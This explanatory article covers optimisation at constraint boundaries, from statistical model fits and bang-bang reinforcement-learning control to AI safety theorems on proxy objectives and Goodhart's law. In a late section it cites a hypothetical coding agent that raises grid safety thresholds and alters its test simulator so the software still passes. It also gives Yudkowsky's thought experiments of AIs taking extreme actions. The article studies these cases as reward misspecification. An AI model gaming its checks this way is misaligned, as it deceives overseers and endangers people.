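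Simplifying a singular model can make its standard errors too small. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of language models, reports that all four of its more complex mixed models were singular. For one of its two experiments, it traces the problem to a grouping with only three families of language models, which is very little data for estimating how much families differ. The main analysis used a simpler model that fitted without trouble, but its standard error for one effect was 0.143, compared with 0.217 in the singular model. The paper treats the larger figure as safer because the simpler model ignored real differences between language models.

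Simulations again show that the warning's meaning depends on the situation. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (2026) reports simulations in which all batches of a product changed at the same rate. A model that allowed the rates to differ estimated their variance as zero in 52 to 57 per cent of data sets, close to the half that theory predicts. These zeros were correct, and the model was only more general than it needed to be.

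In *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (2026), a study of simulated medical trials, the warning was much more informative. One model assumed that the effect of time on each participant was linear. At most 0.3 per cent of its fits were singular when the true effect was linear, compared with between 9 and 31 per cent when it was curved. Most fits of the wrong model still gave no warning, and singular fits were least common in the largest trials, although the model was just as wrong there.

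### When the optimiser stops at zero by mistake

A zero estimate can also result from a failure of the optimiser, as with the length scale stuck at its upper bound in scikit-learn's example. lme4's developers keep two data sets for which a zero variance is wrong, in a test file that win-builder (2026) also reproduces. lme4's Nelder-Mead optimiser gets stuck at zero on both if the user turns off a safeguard that restarts the search when it ends on the edge. The restart, or a different optimiser, finds a positive variance. For one of the data sets, the correct standard deviation between groups is about a fifth of that within groups.

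The same file shows why a restart can't remove every misleading zero. It simulates 60 observations in six groups, with a true group standard deviation of 0.05 and noise of 5. The estimate is zero in 10 of the first 21 data sets. The true variance is positive but too small to detect from the data, and the zeros are not optimiser errors.

A direct check is to compare the likelihood at zero with its value at any candidate optimum inside the range. *On the Need for Spatial Random Effects in Bayesian Regression Models* (2026) describes this check on 7,200 simulated data sets. The software returned exactly zero for 73 of them. The researchers then examined other suspiciously small estimates and confirmed that the optimum was at zero for another 58, so counting only exact zeros would have missed almost half of the boundary optima.

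In factor analysis, the choice of software can matter even more. *Algorithmic jingle jungle* compares versions of the same method in R and in SPSS, another statistics program. The typical difference in how often they produced Heywood cases was zero, but in the most extreme comparison it was 92 percentage points. Refitting the model in a second program is an easy check before treating a Heywood case as evidence against the model.

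## Reinforcement-learning controllers that use only full power

In the problems so far, the optimum was one fixed choice, such as a diet or the radius of a beam. In *reinforcement learning*, the optimum is a rule for choosing actions, which can be at a limit at one moment and away from it the next. A computer learns the rule by trial and error. At each time step, it reads the *state* of a machine, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, sends an *action* to the motors, and receives a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and the objective is the total reward, or *return*. Each motor has an *action range*, usually scaled so that −1 is full power in one direction and 1 is full power in the other.

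Trained policies often switch between the two ends of this range and use little in between. Control theorists call this *bang-bang control* and showed decades ago that it is the fastest way to do some tasks. For example, the fastest way to move a cart to a given spot and stop it there is to push at full power towards the spot and then at full power the other way.

### How the cost of an action decides the answer

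Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explained the pattern with a result from control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle. Suppose the state $s$ of a machine changes over time $t$ according to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1.$$

Here $f(s)$ is how the state would change with the motor off, $a$ is the action, and $g(s)$ is how strongly the action pushes the state. The objective is to maximise

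$$\int_0^T \big[\,r(s) - c(a)\,\big]\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the length of the task, $r(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action.

The maximum principle turns this problem about a whole journey into a small problem at each instant. The best action at any moment must maximise a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big).$$

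The costate $p$ has one entry for each entry of the state. Each entry of $p$ is how much future reward would rise if that part of the state were slightly larger now. ($p^{\top}$ means that we multiply matching entries and add them up.) Only two terms in $H$ depend on the action, so the best action maximises $ka - c(a)$, where $k = p^{\top}g(s)$ is the future reward gained per unit of action.

If actions carry no penalty, maximizing $ka$ is a linear program with one variable, so the optimum is at an end of the range unless $k$ is zero. If the penalty is the absolute value of $a$, each unit of action subtracts 1, so acting helps only when $k$ is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise the best action is zero. If the penalty is $a^2$, the slope of $ka - a^2$ is $k - 2a$, so the best action is $k/2$ unless that falls outside the range.

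| $k$ | Best action, no cost | Best action, absolute cost | Best action, squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the last row shows, full power can be the best action even with a squared cost, if the gain from acting is large enough. With a cost of $wa^2$, the best action is $k/(2w)$, so a very small weight $w$ also keeps the policy at full power most of the time.

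The principle doesn't determine the action if $k$ stays at zero for a while, as presumably happens when a pole is already balanced and the reward doesn't penalize actions. It also assumes continuous time, whereas a simulator moves in steps. Seyde and colleagues judged the steps in their experiments short enough for the theory to be a good approximation.

### Policies with only two commands

During training, most policies for robots output a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the range of possible actions, and the computer draws an action from it. Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin that can only land on −1 or 1 for each motor. They trained both kinds of policy with four quite different algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite. Of the eight tasks they list, such as making a four-legged robot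 run, only two include a penalty for actions.

The two-command policies generally did as well as the Gaussian ones. Seyde and colleagues recorded the actions of trained Gaussian policies over 1,000 steps and found that these policies also mostly used the extremes on several tasks. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the Gaussian policy used full power for the swing and almost none to keep the pole balanced. The two-command policy scored lower on this task because the reward penalizes the use of power, and the policy had to keep using full power while balancing.

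Two other exceptions seem to be caused by the algorithms. SAC with two commands did poorly on the cart-pole tasks, where its policy tended to settle too early, and DreamerV2 did poorly at spinning an object with a finger.

Two-command policies might also do well just because extreme actions lead to more exploration during training. To separate the effect of exploration from the quality of the final policy, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies of both kinds to imitate a trained Gaussian policy. The two-command imitators did about as well as the Gaussian ones on every task except humanoid walking. So extreme actions alone are good enough for most of these rewards, although the test doesn't show that gentler actions would have scored worse.

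### A broken wheel

If the reward doesn't penalize actions, a policy that uses full power meets the objective its designer specified. On a real machine, though, the designer also cares about energy, wear and stability.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, trained a policy to swing up a pole in simulation and then ran it on a real cart with a motor that accepts between −10 and 10 volts. The policy reversed the motor so violently that the cart's plastic wheel slipped and broke in about two seconds. Once, the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 in 0.02 seconds. Xu and Tran say such switching is in some sense closer to the mathematical optimum but wears out the equipment.

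Their reward did include a squared penalty on voltage, but it was small. Full voltage lost 1 point per step, while a pole hanging straight down lost 10. More importantly, the penalty depended on the size of the voltage and not on how fast it changed, and the sudden reversals broke the wheel. The lack of noise in the simulation also contributed. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise, the same violent switching appeared in the simulation.

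They fixed this with a low-pass filter, which moves the voltage only one thirtieth of the way towards the policy's command at each 0.01-second step. A command to go from −10 to 10 volts then changes the voltage by 0.67 volts in the first step. They applied the filter during training too, so the policy learned to work with it. The filter protected the cart, but only one of the policies they then tried in the lab could swing up the pole.

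The voltages in that example weren't at the limit, so the harm came from jerky actions more than from extreme ones. Jerkiness doesn't depend on how large the actions are, since a policy can flicker between 0.2 and 0.4 or hold full power smoothly for ten seconds. *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that removing a humanoid controller's penalties on jerky motion improved how well the robot followed its target movements, but raised the high-frequency share of its actions from 0.009 to 0.063.

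Leaving out an energy penalty doesn't always push actions to the limit either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion*, simulated a small drone that hops on a springy leg. Adding a penalty for wasted electrical power cut its average consumption from about 12.7 to 3.3 watts. Without the penalty, the motors ran at 2,400 to 3,000 radians per second while the leg was on the ground, compared with a top speed of 3,665. Because thrust grows with the square of speed, they produced only about 43 to 67 per cent of their maximum thrust, although the paper describes this version as exploiting that maximum.

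In another version, Chen and colleagues rewarded the drone for being close to a target height, and it hovered there instead of hopping. By their figures, hovering takes slightly more than half of the maximum thrust, so a check for actions at the limit would not have detected that the objective was wrong.

### Action penalties and their price

The usual remedy is to subtract an *action penalty* from the reward, either for large actions or for changes from one action to the next. In tests by Seyde and colleagues, such penalties made actions smaller and smoother. On the running task for the four-legged robot, they also lowered the score on the original reward and made the robot only slightly better at coping with faulty sensors.

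Penalties can also stop a policy from learning at all. Seyde and colleagues made some tasks *sparse*, so that the policy received no reward until it was already doing fairly well, and subtracted half the average squared action at each step. A policy that does nothing then scores zero, while one that tries full power on every motor loses 0.5 per step until it finds some reward. The Gaussian policies stopped exploring and got a return of about zero. The two-command policies receive the same penalty whatever they do, so it didn't affect their choices, and they solved the tasks.

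*World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) reports the same problem in a simulated humanoid. With a plain squared penalty on its actions, the humanoid became almost motionless. With no penalty, its actions were often at their limits. The paper instead penalizes only the part of an action beyond a threshold, such as half power, so small movements incur no penalty. With the suggested settings, full power on one joint incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step.

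Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead introduced their penalty gradually. It applies to the difference between the policy's actions in successive states, and its weight rises steadily from zero during training so that the policy can find the reward first. They put the penalty in the training algorithm rather than in the reward, partly because earlier work had found that penalties in a sparse reward can make actions jerkier.

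They tested the penalty with two algorithms on five simulated tasks. In all ten combinations, it made the actions smoother and the average return was at least as high, though some of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. For a four-legged robot trained with PPO, the return rose from 1,411 to 2,973, while the roughness score fell from 1.46 to 0.13. They also report smoother actions without a loss of performance on a physical robot.

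These results weaken the idea that policies are jerky simply because jerky actions maximize the reward. If a smoother policy earns just as much reward, much of the jerkiness was a by-product of training. The maximum principle explains why full power can be optimal, but it doesn't imply that every jerky policy is optimal.

Some limits also call for a constraint rather than a penalty. *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm that plays badminton. A fuse limits the arm's current to 8 amperes, so training treated this limit as a constraint, and the policy never violated it on the real robot. Occasionally exceeding the torque and speed limits would only cause wear, so the reward penalized those violations instead. In tests, the measured torques and speeds came close to their limits but stayed within them. This gives little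 reason to suspect the objective, because the robot has to move fast to reach the shuttlecock in time.

### Counting saturated actions

Some researchers do measure how often a policy acts at or near a limit, usually called its *saturation* rate. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) measured it on a task where a cart must move to a spot and stop there quickly. The reward was −1 per step, so only time mattered and full thrust was always optimal. The SAC algorithm passes its output through the tanh function, which flattens near the limits. This weakens the learning signal to 19 per cent of its full strength at an action of 0.9, and to 2 per cent at 0.99. Shamass suspected that this would keep the policy from using full thrust, and added a term that restored the signal everywhere in one version and only near the limits in another.

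| Policy | Steps at 90% of full thrust or more | Runs that reached the target | Average steps (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 32% | 100% | 31.6 |
| Extra term everywhere | 99% | 2% | 195.5 |
| Extra term near the limits only | 5% | 58% | 108.6 |

A perfect controller takes 30.3 steps and always uses full thrust. The worst policy uses full thrust almost as often, but it pushes in the wrong direction, because the hard part of the task is knowing when to switch. The ordinary policy does nearly as well as the perfect controller while using full thrust only a third as often. It takes as long as an ideal controller limited to 90 per cent of full thrust, so the last tenth of the thrust saves only 1.3 steps. This saving is a rough multiplier for the thrust limit.

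*Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) included the saturation rate in its pass criteria. The study simulated a leg-rehabilitation robot in which a learned policy adds small corrections to a conventional controller. To pass, a policy had to keep its typical error to 20 millimetres or less and have no more than 5 per cent of its corrections near a limit. Four of five newly trained policies passed. The fifth was near a limit 99.8 per cent of the time, but it would have failed even without the saturation test because its error was 25.4 millimetres.

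The same study retrained the policy with different limits. The error was 12.3 millimetres with half the original limits, 13.2 with the original limits and 15.4 with 1.5 times the original limits. Looser limits didn't help, which suggests that the original ones weren't holding the policy back. But each setting had only one training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

A high saturation rate can also come from the training process. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) attributes it mainly to aggressive exploration, for instance when a high learning rate pushes the policy into the flat part of its output curve, where further learning is slow. Random exploration also inflates the count. If an untrained Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of 1 and the program clips its actions at −1 and 1, about 32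 per cent of actions land on a limit. It therefore makes sense to count saturated actions only after training, with exploration switched off.

The count also depends on where the limits are. Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, investigated why SAC failed on a simulated four-legged robot that PPO could teach to walk in minutes. The action range ran from −100 to 100, so a command could turn a joint by 1,432 degrees. PPO starts with small actions whatever the range, and after training it used less than 5 per cent of the range. SAC spreads its first actions over the whole range, so the robot thrashed about and learned nothing. SAC showed the first signs of learning when Raffin narrowed the range to about 3 per cent of its original width, and it solved the task after two further changes to its settings.

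PPO's saturation rate would have been zero here, even though the search limits were badly wrong. Raffin recommends plotting the distribution of actions and adjusting the limits to fit it. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) instead calculates the limits from how far each joint can move.

Even limits based on the joints can mislead, because an action is often a target position that a simpler controller then tries to reach. Raffin quotes a colleague, Nico Bohlinger, as saying that policies often command positions beyond a joint's range. The further away the target is, the harder the motor pushes, which helps a robot recover from a shove. An extreme command is therefore a way to get more torque, and the joint may never come near its limit.

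## Objectives that leave out something people care about

The policy that broke a cart's plastic wheel had a reward with no term for sudden changes in voltage, even though its designers cared about the wheel. AI safety researchers have studied more generally what an optimiser does to the things its objective omits, and have proved some theorems about it.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises a function of $n$ variables when the objective depends on only $k$ of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

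Russell wrote "often" because an optimiser changes an omitted variable only if that variable affects the objective in some way. Suppose a self-driving car's objective is to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Hard braking and sharp turns save time, so the optimiser selects them even though they make the passengers less comfortable. The radio's volume doesn't affect the journey time, so the optimiser leaves it unchanged.

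Under normal conditions, leaving a variable out of the objective may also do no harm. People rarely tell a taxi driver to avoid crashing, for example. Omitted variables usually improve along with the included ones, or hardly change, but this pattern becomes less reliable as an optimiser searches harder and moves further from normal conditions. Learning the unstated aims from recordings of human drivers would only partly help. If none of the recordings includes a crash, or a driver slowing down to avoid one, the data can't show that avoiding crashes matters more than saving a minute.

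It might seem safer to ask for a moderate amount of something instead of the maximum. Suppose a factory's objective is to make exactly 15 widgets a day, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its output $v$ and 15. The expected penalty is

$$E\big[(v-15)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(v) + \big(E[v]-15\big)^2.$$

An ordinary production plan can make the second term zero. But output still varies because of breakdowns and late deliveries, and the objective rewards any reduction in that variance. If the standard deviation is 2 widgets, the expected penalty is 4. Buying spare machines and hoarding parts might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and the penalty to 0.01. The average output is a moderate 15 widgets, but the optimiser pushes the variance towards its limit of zero, and nothing in the objective limits the spending.

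### Patches that move the optimum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a broader hypothesis called *edge instantiation*: for most objectives that people might write down or teach to an AI, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an edge of the solution space and look bizarre to us. One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's early suggestion to use pictures of smiling faces to teach AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because the score depends on the number of faces and smaller ones leave room for more.

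Yudkowsky also argued that simple patches tend to move the optimum to another edge. Suppose an AI has to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workshop. Its designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which flood the workshop. Next, the designer changes the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets and stopping might succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, but building many machines to keep refilling the cauldron might succeed 99.99 per cent, so the extreme plan still has the higher expected score.

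Dantzig's diets followed the same pattern, moving from vinegar to bouillon cubes to bran to molasses. But in a linear program, a patch would move the optimum to another corner even if the objective were correct, so a new corner doesn't show that the patch has failed.

Some patches work, such as Drela's limit on the strain in a wing. But Drela could look at each shape and see what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky's hypothesis is about AIs that search far more options than people can imagine, and he expects the problem to be much milder in weaker systems. Success with an airfoil is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence for it is mostly thought experiments like the cauldron.

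### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's remark. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state of the world is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$.

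A robot acts for a person who can describe to it only some of the attributes they care about. The robot's proxy objective increases with each attribute described and doesn't depend on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets the proxy as high as the constraints allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To prove it, suppose an omitted attribute $k$ is above its minimum at $s^*$. The robot can then lower $s_k$ slightly, which reduces $C$ and frees resources. Because $C$ is continuous, the robot can use them to raise a listed attribute $j$ by a small amount while keeping the state feasible. The proxy ignores $k$ and rises with $j$, so the new state has a higher proxy value than $s^*$. This contradicts the assumption that $s^*$ has the highest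 possible proxy value, so $s_k^*$ must equal $b_k$.

This reasoning resembles the monotonicity analysis of the pressure in the hydraulic cylinder. Here, the shared resources limit how high the omitted attribute can go, and only its minimum value limits how low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a charity has 10 units of money to divide between vaccines and leaflets, and each unit does 3 units of good if spent on vaccines and 1 if spent on leaflets. Maximizing an objective that includes only vaccines leaves nothing for leaflets, but so does maximizing the correct objective. Leaflet spending is at its minimum in both cases, so that alone doesn't show that the objective omits leaflets.

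### A recommender that ignores well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers include only those two in the proxy.

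Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The best allocation sets all four to 5, for a total utility of 20. The proxy's optimum sets revenue and engagement to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07, and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

The table shows the system moving resources to the two attributes in the proxy. The starting point, which has plenty of diversity and well-being, is invented.

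| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the path, so testing it only there would not reveal the problem. Most of the loss in total utility comes at the end, where the last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and reduces total utility by almost 1.9.

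The problem doesn't show up in the multipliers. When well-being is at zero, a small change in it uses almost none of the budget, because the square of the change is tiny. Loosening the minimum would therefore gain nothing, so the multiplier is zero even though well-being is at its limit. The constraint doesn't count as binding under the definition used for the workshop.

But the same fact means the damage can be repaired with little loss to the proxy. Raising diversity and well-being from 0 to 1 lowers the proxy by 1 per cent and restores total utility to 16. A search for near-optimal alternatives, like the energy planners', could find this design, but someone would still need to point out that well-being matters.

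### When harm is guaranteed

In the recommender, the minimum of zero limits the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to any level $u$ you choose, or lower. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is *compact*, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't extend forever. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough, where how low it has to be depends on $u$.

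The proof reuses the swap from the first theorem. The set of states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, so one state in it has the highest proxy value. If the omitted attribute can still go lower from there, the robot can reduce it slightly to reach a feasible state with a higher proxy value. That state is outside the set, so its utility is less than $u$. A robot that maximizes the proxy will therefore also end up with utility below $u$.

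Compactness depends on how people value the trade. Suppose there are two attributes, $x$ in the proxy and $y$ omitted, and $x + y$ can't exceed zero. The world starts with both at zero. With diminishing returns, utility might be

$$U = (1 - 2^{-x}) + (1 - 2^{-y}),$$

so that further gains in $x$ are worth less and less while further losses of $y$ hurt more and more. With constant returns, it might be $2x + y$.

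| Minimum for $y$ | Proxy's optimum | Utility, diminishing returns | Utility, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $x = 1$, $y = -1$ | −0.5 | 1 |
| −3 | $x = 3$, $y = -3$ | −6.1 | 3 |
| −10 | $x = 10$, $y = -10$ | −1,022 | 10 |

With constant returns, the compactness condition fails because one unit of $x$ is always worth more than the unit of $y$ it replaces. The trade can go on forever, and the proxy's optimum is also the true one. With diminishing returns, the same position has very low true value, which falls further as the limit loosens. A tight limit reduces the harm, as it did for the workshop whose objective left out a cost.

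One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. If it can do this, and the proxy correctly values the listed attributes in that situation, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, the robot would need to avoid disturbing a long and partly unknown list of things.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the extra utility from spending slightly more of the shared resources on it. At the start of the recommender example, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should put revenue and engagement in the proxy at first. As long as the robot doesn't waste resources, small steps that increase a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes are guaranteed to raise utility. When all four attributes reach 5, their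 sensitivities are all 0.1, and the designers should stop because total utility is at its peak. But applying this rule requires knowing roughly how much well-being is worth at each stage, and the designers left well-being out because it was hard to measure.

### Complete objectives with the wrong weights

An objective can also include every attribute people care about and still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the earlier model considers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might respond to everything people care about, but in a simpler way than people do.

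Cross and colleagues studied proxies that rise with every attribute but trade the attributes off differently from people. They assume that the set of feasible combinations is bounded. A proxy of this kind can then lead to an outcome as bad as a given level if and only if the frontier of best trade-offs contains a state that bad. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant with an objective that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

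Wrong weights can do more damage to the recommender than leaving attributes out. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the optimum has revenue at 9.9 and the rest at about 1. Total utility is 12.8, less than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes. No attribute is at its minimum, so a search for neglected attributes would miss the error. The optimum uses the whole attention budget, but that doesn't reveal the error either, because the correct optimum also uses all of it.

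A small misplaced reward can change which policy is optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching a final goal earns a large reward $M$, after which the system spends a long time in an ordinary state. A faulty proxy adds a reward of $M/20$ for each step spent at an intermediate stage, such as having money to spend. If a complete cycle takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about $M/1000$ per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns fifty times as much. The optimal policy therefore stays there and never reaches the goal.

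The harmful optimum may not be near any edge. Cross and colleagues also considered a proxy that is nearly correct almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the state people value least. A thin enough spike stays within any limit, however strict, that the designers set on the share of states where the proxy may be wrong, and a strong optimiser will find it. If the worst state is in the middle of the space, so is the spike. But their proof shows only that such proxies exist. They consider the spike unnatural and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

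### Why true and false rewards both lead to corners

The recommender's utility rose for a while and then fell, a pattern people often associate with *Goodhart's law*. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explained in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how this pattern can occur when a program learns a policy from a proxy reward.

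A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total count is then 10. A policy that chooses the first action 30 per cent of the time has the counts (3, 7). If the first action earns 1 and the second earns nothing, the policy's return is 3.

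For any reward function, the return is a weighted sum of this kind, with the rewards as the weights, so it is linear in the counts. With a finite number of states and actions, the counts that policies can achieve form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners, like a polygon in more dimensions. In the example, it is the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program.

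The true reward and the proxy both have an optimal policy at a corner, so finding a policy there doesn't show which of them the program was optimising. A corner policy always takes the same action in the same state, but that action can be gentle, so the policy doesn't have to run a motor at full power.

The proxy and true rewards can be highest at different corners, and the path that training takes explains why the true reward rises and then falls. Suppose the achievable policies form a triangle in which $x$ and $y$ are at least −1 and $x + y$ is at most 1. Training starts at (0, 0). The proxy reward is $x + 0.6y$ and the true reward is $0.6x + y$. The last column shows a different possible true reward, $x + 0.2y$.

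| Policy | Proxy | True reward | Other possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge (0.625, 0.375) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Proxy's best corner (2, −1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| True reward's best corner (−1, 2) | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Training first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The direction that raises the true reward fastest is only 28 degrees away, so the true reward rises too, reaching 0.75 when the path meets the edge $x + y = 1$. The path can't cross the edge, so it turns and follows it, and $y$ falls by one unit for each unit that $x$ gains. The proxy gives more weight to $x$ than to $y$, so it keeps rising, while the true reward falls to 0.2 at the corner.

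If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward can't fall before the path meets an edge, and it need not fall afterwards. With the reward in the last column, the same turn along the same edge is a large improvement.

### Stopping at the edge

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward falls in simulated environments, including small grids, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each run, they chose two reward functions at random, one of them the true reward, and created a series of proxies between them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure includes even tiny falls, and randomly chosen rewards may not resemble the mistakes people make, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects have the problem.

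They also derived a rule for stopping in time. It needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance through the polytope drops below

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after discarding any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

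In the triangle, the proxy's vector has a length of about 1.17, so the threshold is 0.55 when $\theta$ is 28 degrees. The proxy gains 1.17 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, but only 0.28 along it. This is below the threshold, so training stops when it reaches the edge, with a true reward of 0.75. If someone wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.20, and training would continue to the corner.

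The rule is deliberately pessimistic. It stops if any reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if most would rise. If the true reward were the one in the last column of the table, stopping at the edge would give 0.70 instead of 1.8.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost about 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Losses varied a lot between runs. In the random worlds, where the average loss was smallest, the typical run lost only about 0.1 per cent, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

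Finding $\theta$ is harder, because it requires knowing roughly how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the data used to learn the reward, or from an expensive but accurate check such as expert judgement. Overestimating $\theta$ only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. The polytope is also too complicated to calculate exactly for a system with many states, so they approximated the path in their experiments.

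### Highly capable optimisers

Losing true reward isn't necessarily catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked when a very capable optimiser with an imperfect objective would do worse than an incompetent one. Their theory is about objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues compare two levels of performance. The first is the best that a policy can do if it contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second comes from expertly optimising an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such an objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a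 threshold set between these two levels.

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Each change improves the score and makes a serious blackout more likely. The designers could patch the objective once they noticed this, but the paper argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

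Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. A simple version gives the idea. Suppose that any one of $L$ equally likely situations may arise, each with its own set of attainable outcomes, and that the designer has to fix the objective before knowing which. Each outcome is acceptable with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the optimiser's chosen outcome is to be acceptable with probability $p$, where $p$ is greater than $q$, the objective must contain at least

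$$L\left[\,p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The number of situations multiplies the requirement because the objective needs an acceptable first choice in every one of them.

Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is acceptable, the designer wants an even chance of success, and there are a million situations. The bracket is then 2.3, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome for the coding agent, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information depends on their figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

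The result also depends on the assumption that outcomes are independent, so that a judgement about one gives no information about any other. In practice, someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. A second theorem allows a single judgement to cover a whole group of similar outcomes, and the paper argues that the requirement would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. But if one broad group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does today", were attainable in 90 per cent of situations, the multiplier $L$ would shrink to about 1.1 and the theorem would require very little. Whether the result applies to real systems therefore depends largely on how far human preferences generalise in this way.

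In the theorem, the danger comes from the optimiser's ability to find and reach whatever outcome the faulty objective ranks highest. Boundaries play no part, because the outcomes in the model have no positions relative to one another, so there is no edge for an optimum to lie on.

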